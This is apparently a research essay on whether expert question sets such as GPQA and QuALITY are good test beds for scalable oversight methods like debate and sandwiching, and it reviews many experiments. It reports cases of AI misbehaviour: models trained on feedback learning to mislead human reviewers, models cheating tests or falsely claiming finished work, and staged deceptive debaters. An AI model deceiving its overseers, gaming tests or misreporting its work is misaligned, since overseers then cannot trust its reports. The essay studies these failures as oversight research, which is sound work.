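The simplest remedy is to use an older model that scores between the two groups. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-4o scored between 50% and 54% on Diamond, depending on the version, well above the non-experts and well below the experts, so researchers can run the 2022 design with it today. But people who learn to catch GPT-4o's mistakes may not catch those of a model that makes far fewer and explains them better.

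Another option is to keep the strong model and replace the human overseer with a weak one. GPT-3.5 scored 31% on Diamond, close to the non-experts' 34%. It costs about a fifth of a cent per question by Vals AI's figures, compared with about $50 for half an hour of a person's time at GPQA's rates, so researchers could afford thousands of judgments. But a model that matches non-experts' scores may not judge arguments as they do. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker models.

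Laypeople can also oversee a strong model if researchers prevent them from scoring well by simply copying its answers. Researchers can have the model argue for a wrong option on half of the questions, so that a person who accepts every answer scores 50%. A few errors in the answer key do little harm here, because a perfect judge who lost five points to them would still score 95%, far above 50%.

This seems to measure the right skill, telling good arguments from bad ones. Its weakness is that the wrong answers are staged. A model told to defend a wrong answer may argue differently from one that is mistaken or one that is trying to mislead people for its own reasons.

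### Building something harder

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old recipe for reasoning tests as text-only tasks with easily graded answers that human experts can complete within several hours. It calls this recipe obsolete and proposes giving up at least one of these features. The proposals are meant for measuring ability, and some would suit oversight research much better than others.

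In one task with images, Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the instructions each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%. Humans seem to do better, but nearly anyone would with half an hour, so the task offers no gap between experts and non-experts to study.

Epoch AI suggests using longer tasks, such as long runs of strategy games and very large software projects. These could restore the experts' lead over models, but a person might need days to judge one result, and an experiment needs hundreds of judgments.

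For answers that are hard to grade, Epoch AI recommends using institutions in which people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to real oversight, where nobody has an answer key. But without a key, there is no independent way to check whether the judges were right.

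**Tasks beyond human experts.** Epoch AI has collected mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a program can check.

New sets are also expensive, and they may not stay difficult for long. In a discussion among Epoch AI's staff, the host mentions costs in the millions of dollars. Tom Adamczewski describes MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and from watching it run. He intended it to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before its release. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, recommends trying a few sample tasks on current models before building the rest. He adds that a set which saturates on the day of its release is still informative, because it shows that models can do tasks of that kind.

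A group at Google DeepMind has made the questions easier instead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The five best models get 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average drops to 85.8% when a model has to succeed consistently over repeated tries and four related versions of a task.

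The same idea could spread out the scores on Diamond. If two models get 96.3% and 93.4% on one try and their mistakes are random, they will get about 86% and 76% of the questions right four times in a row, so the gap grows from three points to ten. But if they miss the same questions every time because the answer keys are wrong, repeating the test won't widen the gap.

### Problems that nobody has solved

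Unsolved problems with checkable answers remove the need for an expert at the top. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the 18th century that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. In 1966 two mathematicians used a computer to find that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Finding these numbers took a long search, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. There was no existing answer key that could have contained an error. The program that checks an answer can still contain a mistake, and each contributor to Epoch AI's problems writes their own checking program.

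Burnham says that the hardest part is thinking of suitable problems, because few unsolved problems are both interesting and easy to check by program. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so some of these problems may soon be solved. Epoch AI also suggests optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, which have no fixed top score and so don't saturate in the usual way.

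Anyone with the checking program can judge a solution without skill or help, so to study oversight, researchers would have to withhold the program. People would judge a proposed solution from the model's explanation, and researchers would then run the program to see who was right. The program would take the place of the experts in sandwiching, and it would work however capable the model became. But the design would be limited to problems with this unusual structure, and an oversight method that works on them might fail on a question about chemistry or medicine that no program can check.

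## What happened when these sets were used in oversight experiments?

Most oversight experiments with these question sets have compared two-expert debate with consultancy, in which a single expert defends the wrong answer half the time. Debate has mostly beaten consultancy. Whether it also beats giving the judge no help seems to depend on why the judge can't answer the question.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

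QuALITY's questions are about short stories, so researchers can make anyone a non-expert by hiding the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* did this with 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, who served as both debaters and judges. A debate went like this:

1. The judge saw a question and two possible answers, and estimated how likely each was.
2. Two debaters who had the story each defended one answer. They could write up to 750 characters per turn, including 250 characters of quotation. Software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew they were real.
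3. The judge commented, gave a new estimate, and either stopped or paid a small penalty for another round.

The researchers took questions from QuALITY's hard half and kept only those that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. They also dropped questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation would have settled them. The stories were fiction and the judges couldn't see the text, so they had almost nothing to go on. In 91% of the debates, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. Bowman and colleagues had to exclude participants who did too well on their own, a problem that hiding the text avoids.

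Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with AI debaters and both human and AI judges.

| Experts and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge with the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (NYU) | not tested | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 experts, human judges (NYU) | not tested | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
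| GPT-4 Turbo experts, human judges (Khan) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 Turbo experts, model judges (Khan) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate appears to fail in the second row because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time. So as the experts got better at arguing, judges became less accurate with consultancy and more accurate with debate. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they had a model write several arguments and used the most persuasive one.

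These results favor debate, but much of its advantage probably comes from the text being hidden from the judge. In the NYU experiment, 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies happened because the judge never got key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, which was usually enough for the judge to answer correctly.

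Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, criticise QuALITY for this reason. They point out that in Khan's results, quotations alone helped judges more than quotations and arguments together, and extra rounds of debate didn't help. Debate is supposed to work because each side exposes the other's mistakes, and there was little sign of that in these results.

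### When nothing is hidden

A lack of expertise is a different kind of gap. Suppose two debaters disagree about which product a chemical reaction gives. One quotes a textbook to show that it mostly gives the more stable product, and the other quotes a textbook to show that it mostly gives the product that forms faster. Both quotations are genuine. Which one applies depends on the temperature, among other things, and a judge who doesn't know this can't use either of them.

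Kenton and colleagues compared the two kinds of gap across nine tasks, using 128 two-option questions from each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters and consultants, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

In three of the tasks the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters had. All but the weakest judge did better after a debate than alone or after a consultancy. But every judge did best when it could read the text.

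Five other tasks had no images and hid nothing from the judge. Debate again beat consultancy, but that is a low bar, because a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, the results were mixed:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better (*p* = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse.

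GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, since they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. The result was significant for one of the four judges, which is weak evidence that debate helps.

GPQA appeared in both groups. In one version, debaters and judge saw only the question. In the other, the debaters also had the question writer's explanation of the correct answer and could quote from it. Using the same questions twice is a good way to compare the two gaps, but the explanation both gives the debaters something to quote and tells them why the right answer is right. The best models of early 2024 got only about half of GPQA Diamond right, so without the explanation a debater with the correct answer often wouldn't have known how to defend it. In the version with the explanation, the debater with the wrong answer also had to quote from a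 text that argued against it.

A fairer comparison would give both debaters the explanation every time but let them quote from it only half the time. It would also need more than 128 questions, because with that many the margin of error on a score near 50% is about nine points. Kenton and colleagues ran their significance tests on whole groups of tasks, not on GPQA alone.

They also read 24 debates from two other sets in which their strongest judge had been wrong. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. In 6 of the 12 about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater took advantage of it, so some apparent judging errors were due to badly written questions.

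### People with the web and a model's answer

The second study by Recchia and colleagues comes closest to GPQA's own conditions, with human judges and an open web. They recruited 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Experts wrote the questions or reworded existing ones so that pasting a question into a search engine wouldn't find the answer. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right.

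For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without chatbots. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought at least one item on the list was likely to lead people toward the correct answer.

The people with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, so neither group did better than someone who copied all of GPT-4's answers. Anyone who caught all its mistakes would have scored 100%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

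The first study, in which 192 people questioned a model without web access, had a slightly more hopeful result. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right more often than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, though their overall accuracy was not significantly better. When the AI could choose which answer to defend, debate similarly made Kenton's model judges much better at rejecting its wrong choices and a little worse at accepting its right ones.

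### FindTheFlaws

All of these experiments count a judge as successful if they reach the right answer. But a judge can correctly reject a bad solution because of a step that was fine, and there is little reason to expect that judge to do well on harder problems. The score also doesn't distinguish between an honest debater winning with a sound argument and winning with a plausible falsehood.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, therefore moved from final answers to reasoning. They collected long solutions and arguments, some sound and some not, and recorded what was wrong with the bad ones. There are five sets:

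- **Modified TheoremQA** has 95 questions, mostly in mathematics, science and engineering. GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution, and the researchers checked and revised the result.
- **Adversarial MedQA** has 319 medical exam questions, chosen so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. Two clinicians reviewed each of its answers. On 97 questions neither clinician agreed with the answer key, so the researchers tested models only on the other 222.
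- **CELS** has 452 model-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban. At least two experts marked every sentence.
- **GPQA Diamond Plus** has 191 of Diamond's 198 questions, each with a correct step-by-step solution and a deceptive one.
- **Python650** has 648 programming problems, half of them with a subtle bug in the solution. It also has arguments for and against each solution, which two programmers checked.

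For GPQA Diamond Plus, the researchers hired 20 experts, 17 of whom had a relevant PhD. GPT-4 drafted the deceptive solutions, and the experts rewrote most of them to make the errors subtler, aiming to fool a non-expert who had time to search the web. The paper's tests used models and experts, so they don't show whether the solutions fool non-experts.

The researchers also found problems with Diamond itself. The experts disagreed with the original question writers on seven questions, and in several of those cases a GPQA validator had already expressed doubt. The researchers also changed the options in 19 questions, most often because an expert couldn't build a good deceptive argument for any of the existing wrong answers. Those questions were suitable for an exam, but a debate over them would have been one-sided.

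Five models from late 2024 and early 2025 then had to classify each solution as sound or flawed and explain any flaws. Another model compared their explanations with the experts' notes. For CELS, models and experts judged individual sentences.

| | Right verdict, best model | Right verdict, experts | Right error, best model | Right error, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 76% | not tested | 65% | not tested |
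| Modified TheoremQA | 88% | not tested | 75% | not tested |
| Adversarial MedQA | 84% | 58% | 66% | 34% |
| CELS, law | 89% | 90% | 82% | 59% |
| CELS, Lojban | 84% | 92% | 72% | 87% |
| CELS, surgery | 91% | 91% | 82% | 85% |
| Python650, solutions | 97% | 98% | not tested | not tested |
| Python650, arguments about solutions | 90% | 92% | 61% | 60% |

Experts clearly beat every model only on Lojban. In medicine they did far worse than the best models, but the clinicians also disagreed with each other a lot, so the notes used as the standard may be unreliable.

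The GPQA results show why verdicts alone can mislead. OpenAI's o3-mini rejected 96% of the deceptive solutions, but it also rejected 44% of the correct ones. The prompt told models to pay special attention to subtle errors, which may have made them too suspicious. o3-mini named the right error in only 62% of the deceptive solutions, so about a third of its correct rejections seem to have been for the wrong reason.

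That share may be too high, because people can reasonably disagree about which step contains the first error. The researchers had no human experts to measure this disagreement, so they gave a model both the correct and the deceptive solution and asked it to find the first error. The model agreed with the experts only 74% of the time.

Bad reasoning behind a right verdict was also common in Python650. The programmers found faults in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict about the code. But such faults are hard to identify. For these arguments, one programmer's description of the flaw matched the other's only 26% of the time, and the best model's description matched 24% of the time.

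With these labels, researchers could ask a human judge after a debate to identify the faulty step, which tests understanding much better than asking the judge to choose between two answers. The main weakness is that people and models planted many of the errors, so those errors may not resemble a capable model's real mistakes.

### Stronger models since 2025

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tested debate again on GPQA, and also on SuperGPQA and HLE. Two strong models answered each question, and a weaker model judged. The researchers kept only questions on which the two models disagreed and one was right. In ordinary debate, each model had to defend its first answer, while in the alternative, the models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and could change their answers.

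Judges were right 49.2% of the time after debates, about the same as guessing, so on average the debates did not help them decide which side to believe. After the collaborative version, they were right 62.1% of the time.

The task was harder because the researchers removed every question on which the two strong models agreed. It is also unclear whether the 62.1% is a success for oversight, since the improvement may come largely from two honest models correcting each other. When the models come to agree, the judge mostly accepts their answer, and the paper's analysis concludes that the judge's ability then matters little. The researchers assume that the models are honest and acknowledge that both methods are vulnerable if they aren't.

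Carro and colleagues had better results with human judges, who became more accurate after debates about scientific and technological discoveries. Their model judges gained much less from the same material. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, which was barely significant, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which was not significant. Both models knew most of the answers before the debates, so the questions created a much smaller gap for them than for people.

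People who know little about a question may be easy to mislead when they hear only one side. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models persuaded people who had little confidence in their own view of false claims as easily as true ones. The truth had an advantage mainly among people who were already confident in it. A physicist reading a GPQA chemistry question would usually have little confidence. Hearing an opposing side seems to help with easier material. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate beat consultancy for every type of judge it tested, human or model, but those claims didn't come from an expert question set.

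Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found the clearest gains without hiding anything from the judge, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They found most available benchmarks either saturated or full of unreliable labels, so they used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which a program can mark. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. The gap in ability could be very large. On the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

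Adding a critic improved on consultancy in three of the five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. The gain came mainly from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions. Nearly all of it came from the critic's opening statement, and the rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic was involved. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. They regard this as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

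It fits the older results fairly well. A critic can name an input that makes a program fail, or show that a puzzle solution doesn't match the examples. A weak judge can check either objection, just as the judges in the QuALITY debates could rely on a genuine quotation. For many GPQA questions, a critic can't offer anything so easy to check.

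## Is this the kind of difficulty that oversight has to handle?

A GPQA chemistry question is difficult for a physicist because the physicist lacks expertise in chemistry, not because anyone has withheld information. Half an hour of searching the web doesn't usually close that gap. Researchers also know the right answer, so marking a judgment takes almost no effort. Few other materials for oversight experiments have all these advantages.

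Such sets also make failure harmless. Bowman and colleagues point out that experts in a sandwiching experiment can catch mistakes before they affect the outside world. This matters because most fields correct their errors when later work fails, but a wrong judgment that an AI system is safe may be discovered only after the system is released. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that methods for such judgments have to work the first time.

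The same paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, also supplies several of the best reasons to doubt that exam questions are good practice. (One of its authors is Geoffrey Irving, who helped to propose practising on questions with known answers in 2019.)

### Questions that someone has already settled

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on the right answer and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree. GPQA's questions are designed to be crisp, but Bowkis and colleagues worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a model's results on honesty tests imply about its behaviour after release.

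These question sets may test the kinds of tasks where people will need oversight least. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on tasks that are easier to check than to do, argues that AI will solve every solvable task whose results are easy to check, because developers can train models on such tasks. Questions with an answer key are easy to check, and models now score 96% on GPQA Diamond, one of these sets.

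An answer can also look settled only because a whole field shares a mistake. In 1880, two physicists would both have answered "the ether" if asked separately what carries light waves.

Still, an experiment needs an answer that the researchers know and the judge doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues recommend much the same method, using tasks that are easy for experts to supervise and hard for non-experts, but they want the tasks to be fuzzy. Researchers could keep GPQA's experts and non-experts and change the questions. For example, a biologist might decide whether an experiment supports its stated conclusion, and a physicist with an AI assistant would try to reach the same verdict.

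The answer key would be less certain. Suppose each expert gives the better of two verdicts 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated. Two experts would then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases, so a judge as good as an expert would get only that score against a key written by one expert. Using several experts per question would raise the score but cost several times as much.

Having the answers also tempts researchers to share them. In the 2022 experiment, participants saw the right answer after each question. They learned little from this feedback, since their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first half of the questions and the second. But Bowman and colleagues count the feedback among the main limitations of their results, because real overseers must decide for themselves when a method is reliable enough to use. Researchers can easily fix this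 by withholding the answers until the end.

### Short questions and long work

A GPQA question fits on a page, while a person supervising an AI system may have to judge weeks of its work. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a safety assessment that combines many studies. Even when each study is sound, the assessment can be wrong if it treats the studies as independent.

Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rest on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false and would make them all wrong if it were, the chance is at least 5%. A judge could do very well on 198 separate science questions without having to notice a shared assumption.

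The usual reply is that many proposed oversight methods break long tasks into parts small enough for a person to judge, and some of those parts would look a lot like exam questions. If a method can't help a physicist with one step in a synthesis, it won't help with the whole synthesis, so failure on short questions is good evidence that a method would fail on longer work.

Success is less so. Some of the parts will still call for judgment, and Bowkis and colleagues note that existing methods assume the parts can be recombined simply, like the steps of a deductive argument. Combining uncertain results is a separate skill that needs its own test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well AI agents predict sets of correlated events, and researchers could give human judges similar problems.

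### Answering and checking

GPQA's 34% measures how well non-experts answer questions, whereas an overseer usually has an answer already and must check it. Checking can be much easier than answering, as with a sudoku that may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. It can also be much harder. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a new diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but would take years to test.

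*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several reasons why checking an answer can be easier than producing one. People recognise a name on a list more easily than they recall it, and for many problems, testing a solution takes less work than finding one. Recognition won't help a physicist much with chemistry they never learned, but testing a solution might.

An answer is also easier to check when supporting evidence comes with it. Suppose someone is asked for a number that is the product of exactly two primes, multiplies 1,009 by 1,013, and answers 1,022,117. A checker who sees only that number has to factor it, but one who also gets the two factors only has to multiply them and quickly test that both are prime. An overseer can send back any answer that comes without such evidence.

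Some claims are easier to prove by demonstration than others. A programmer who says that a piece of software has a security hole can prove it by breaking in. The claim that it has no holes covers every possible attack, so no single demonstration can establish it. Debate and similar methods try to address this by having a second model look for flaws, so that the judge only has to check the ones it reports, but if it reports none, the judge still can't be sure there are none.

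Researchers could measure how much easier it is to check an answer on GPQA than to produce one. By the earlier correction for guessing, non-experts know about 12% of the answers. Suppose they see one proposed answer per question, and half of the proposals are right. If they can check only the questions they could have answered and must guess on the rest, they will judge 0.12 + 0.88/2 = 56% of the proposals correctly. A score well above 56% would show that the set exaggerates how hard oversight is.

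*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three AI models write solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then check their own steps. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right, which the paper takes as a sign that checking tends to be easier than solving. But if 70% of a model's steps are sound, it can score 70% by approving every step without checking anything. The comparison therefore shows only that the models did better than blind approval, which is a much weaker finding.

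### Mistakes and persuasion

GPQA's question writers made the wrong options tempting, but nobody argues for those options unless a researcher arranges it. An overseer may have to judge wrong answers that a model's training has made convincing.

Bowkis and colleagues describe how this could happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of error and reviewers notice 80. Training on the reviewers' feedback removes those 80 and leaves the other 20. The reviewers' success rate falls from 80% to close to zero, although their skill hasn't changed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives some evidence of this effect. People judging a model's answers made more errors, and approved more wrong answers, after the model had been trained on human feedback.

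A model may also make errors that reviewers don't think to look for because no person would make them. And some wrong answers already go beyond honest mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

Explanations can make people worse at judging AI answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people to judge AI answers that were right half the time, and measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was very high when people read an explanation arguing for the answer, and lowest when they read points for and against it.

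Model judges have a similar weakness, which instructions can reduce. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten models that judge answers to questions with images. Telling them to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with explanations alone, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13%. The effects varied by judge.

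Researchers can add persuasion to a question set. Bowman and colleagues note that in a debate, even a normally helpful model must argue as well as it can for a wrong answer, which makes the experiment harder and more realistic. These staged arguments may still be less convincing than those of a model that has learned from thousands of judgments what people accept.

Question sets could also help test that. Researchers could train a model to win judges' approval on half of the questions, then measure how often the judges approve wrong answers on the other half. Settled answers, which look like a weakness of these question sets, are an advantage here because researchers need an answer key to tell whether the judges' approval still matches the truth.

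### Questions chosen because somebody failed them

Selecting questions that current models get wrong may produce a set about obscure facts, such as the tendons in a hummingbird's tail. An oversight method that works on these questions may not help when future models know things that people don't.

People wrote the questions in ANLI, about whether one sentence follows from another, to fool the language models of the time. ImageNet-A has ordinary photographs that image-recognition models had trouble classifying. Ren and colleagues found that scores on these two older filtered sets later had correlations of 81.5% and 97.9%, respectively, with models' general ability. If the filters had mostly selected odd examples, these correlations should have been lower.

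That is reassuring about filtered sets in one way, but it also means the difficulty faded as models improved, so the questions today's models get wrong are a poor guide to what will stay hard.

GPQA relies mainly on the failures of people, which change slowly. A physicist in ten years will probably know no more organic chemistry than one today. But a chemist can explain the subject to a physicist, because people have already explained it in textbooks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that future systems may rely on concepts that no human has.

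Recchia and colleagues raise a related problem in *FindTheFlaws*. A model may be right because it recognises a pattern that it can't put into words, as when it predicts the next word of a document. If another answer is easier to defend, debate may reward the model for choosing that answer instead. GPQA and HLE contain few questions of this kind, because the question writers had to explain their answers.

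No current question set can reproduce a gap in ability between overseers and AI that doesn't exist yet, but researchers can vary the gaps they have. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models the chance of successful oversight as a function of the abilities of both the overseer and the system being overseen. It applies this model to four games, including debate and one about hidden flaws in code. The same approach would work with GPQA, using judges who range from specialists to people with no science degree. If a method helps less as judges know less, one good result with physicists is weak evidence that it will work across larger gaps.

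A review of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems, cited by Recchia and colleagues in *Confirmation bias*, gives some reason to expect such a decline. The combination typically beat both the people and the AI when the people were better than the AI, but it typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

### What *Safetywashing* found

The complaint by Ren and colleagues, that a higher score on these sets may only reflect a more capable model, comes from a wider study of safety tests. The method had three steps:

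1. They collected chat models' scores on 12 ability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They found the weighted combination of these scores along which the models differed most (the first principal component). It accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's ability score.
3. They ranked 26 models by ability and by their scores on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They did the same with the computing power used in training, for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

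| | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS (recognising what is morally acceptable) | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Sycophancy (not just repeating the user's view) | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They conclude that GPQA and QuALITY are simply ability tests, and that many methods developed with them and labeled as oversight are general improvements.

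The first conclusion is right, and the numbers may understate it for QuALITY. If one component explains 71% of the variation in 12 tests, a typical test's correlation with that component is about √0.71, or 84%. QuALITY's correlation is higher, at 88.8%, and GPQA's is only a little lower, at 77.7%.

Later work broadly supports the concern. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability tests than with other tests of the same kind. (Tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning also ranked models so similarly that Desai and colleagues could not tell the two abilities apart.)

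*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds that a safety benchmark's correlation with ability depends heavily on how researchers calculate the score. The paper examined R-Judge, which asks models whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. The share of safe records that models correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.07 with GPQA scores. When the score also counted the unsafe records that models caught, the correlation was 0.49. Wang and colleagues used GPQA Diamond as one of their two measures of ability, which suggests that they accept Ren's point about it.

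But researchers can learn little about oversight methods from the correlations, because an experiment can compare several methods with the same model. Suppose non-experts get 60% of the questions right by chatting with a model and 70% by judging a debate between two copies of it. The model's own score is the same in both cases, so its general ability can't explain the difference. Sandwiching even requires scores that track ability, so that researchers can pick a model that scores between the two groups of people.

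*Safetywashing* itself gives an example of this distinction. Across models, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, has a correlation of more than 95% with accuracy. Ren and colleagues accept that it may still isolate the quality of confidence estimates when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

Ren and colleagues reply that people don't keep to such rules. Researchers who studied image recognition on corrupted pictures once used scores that controlled for general ability, but later work drifted away from them. If a safety score becomes popular and stronger models do better on it, companies will be under pressure to raise it by making their models stronger. Ren and colleagues therefore want tests that control for ability by design.

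*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) scores an oversight method by how much it favours telling the truth over deceiving the judge. A company can't raise this score simply by reporting that its model did better on an exam. A model's ability can still affect the score, because debate has worked better with more persuasive debaters, so researchers should also report which models they used.

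### What would show that results carry over

The most useful evidence would come from running the same oversight methods on the question sets and on tasks whose correct answers become known only later. If the methods rank in the same order on both, the question sets are a good guide to which method to use. The scores needn't match, because the tasks may be much harder than the questions.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one source of such tasks is research finished after a model's training data ends. Judges could read a project's plans and early data, hear the model's argument about what they imply, and give a verdict. Researchers would then compare that verdict with the eventual result. Software security would also work, since a successful attack can later prove a judge wrong.

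Agreement between two rankings is weak evidence when they cover only a few methods. Two unrelated rankings will put three methods in the same order one time in six, and five methods one time in 120. Wang and colleagues show that a small comparison can mislead: two safety tests seemed to rank seven models in roughly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

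Each ranking also has to be reliable. If five methods have true accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, about 385 independent judgments per method are enough to make it rare for any two to be ranked in the wrong order. Testing all five methods on both kinds of task takes 3,850 judgments, which would cost about $190,000 at half an hour per judgment and GPQA's rate of pay. Judging research plans would take longer and cost more.

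The comparison should include two baselines, judges with no help and judges who accept every answer the model gives. It should also count the wrong answers judges accept separately from the right answers they reject. On R-Judge, a model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models. An oversight method could likewise look good by making judges suspicious of everything.

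The two kinds of task should also differ in format. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format was a better predictor of how similarly two tests ranked models than a shared subject was. If judges choose between two options in both kinds of task, a method might come first in both because it suits that format.

A partial test of this kind already exists, and its results aren't encouraging. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate helped most model judges only when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see. Which of two methods worked better therefore depended on why the judge couldn't answer, even though both kinds of task had answer keys.

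Tasks whose answers become known only later are also hard to reuse. Once a result is public, the next model may learn it in training, so researchers would need new projects for each generation of models. A question set is easier to reuse because it still works when the model knows the answers, as long as the judges don't.
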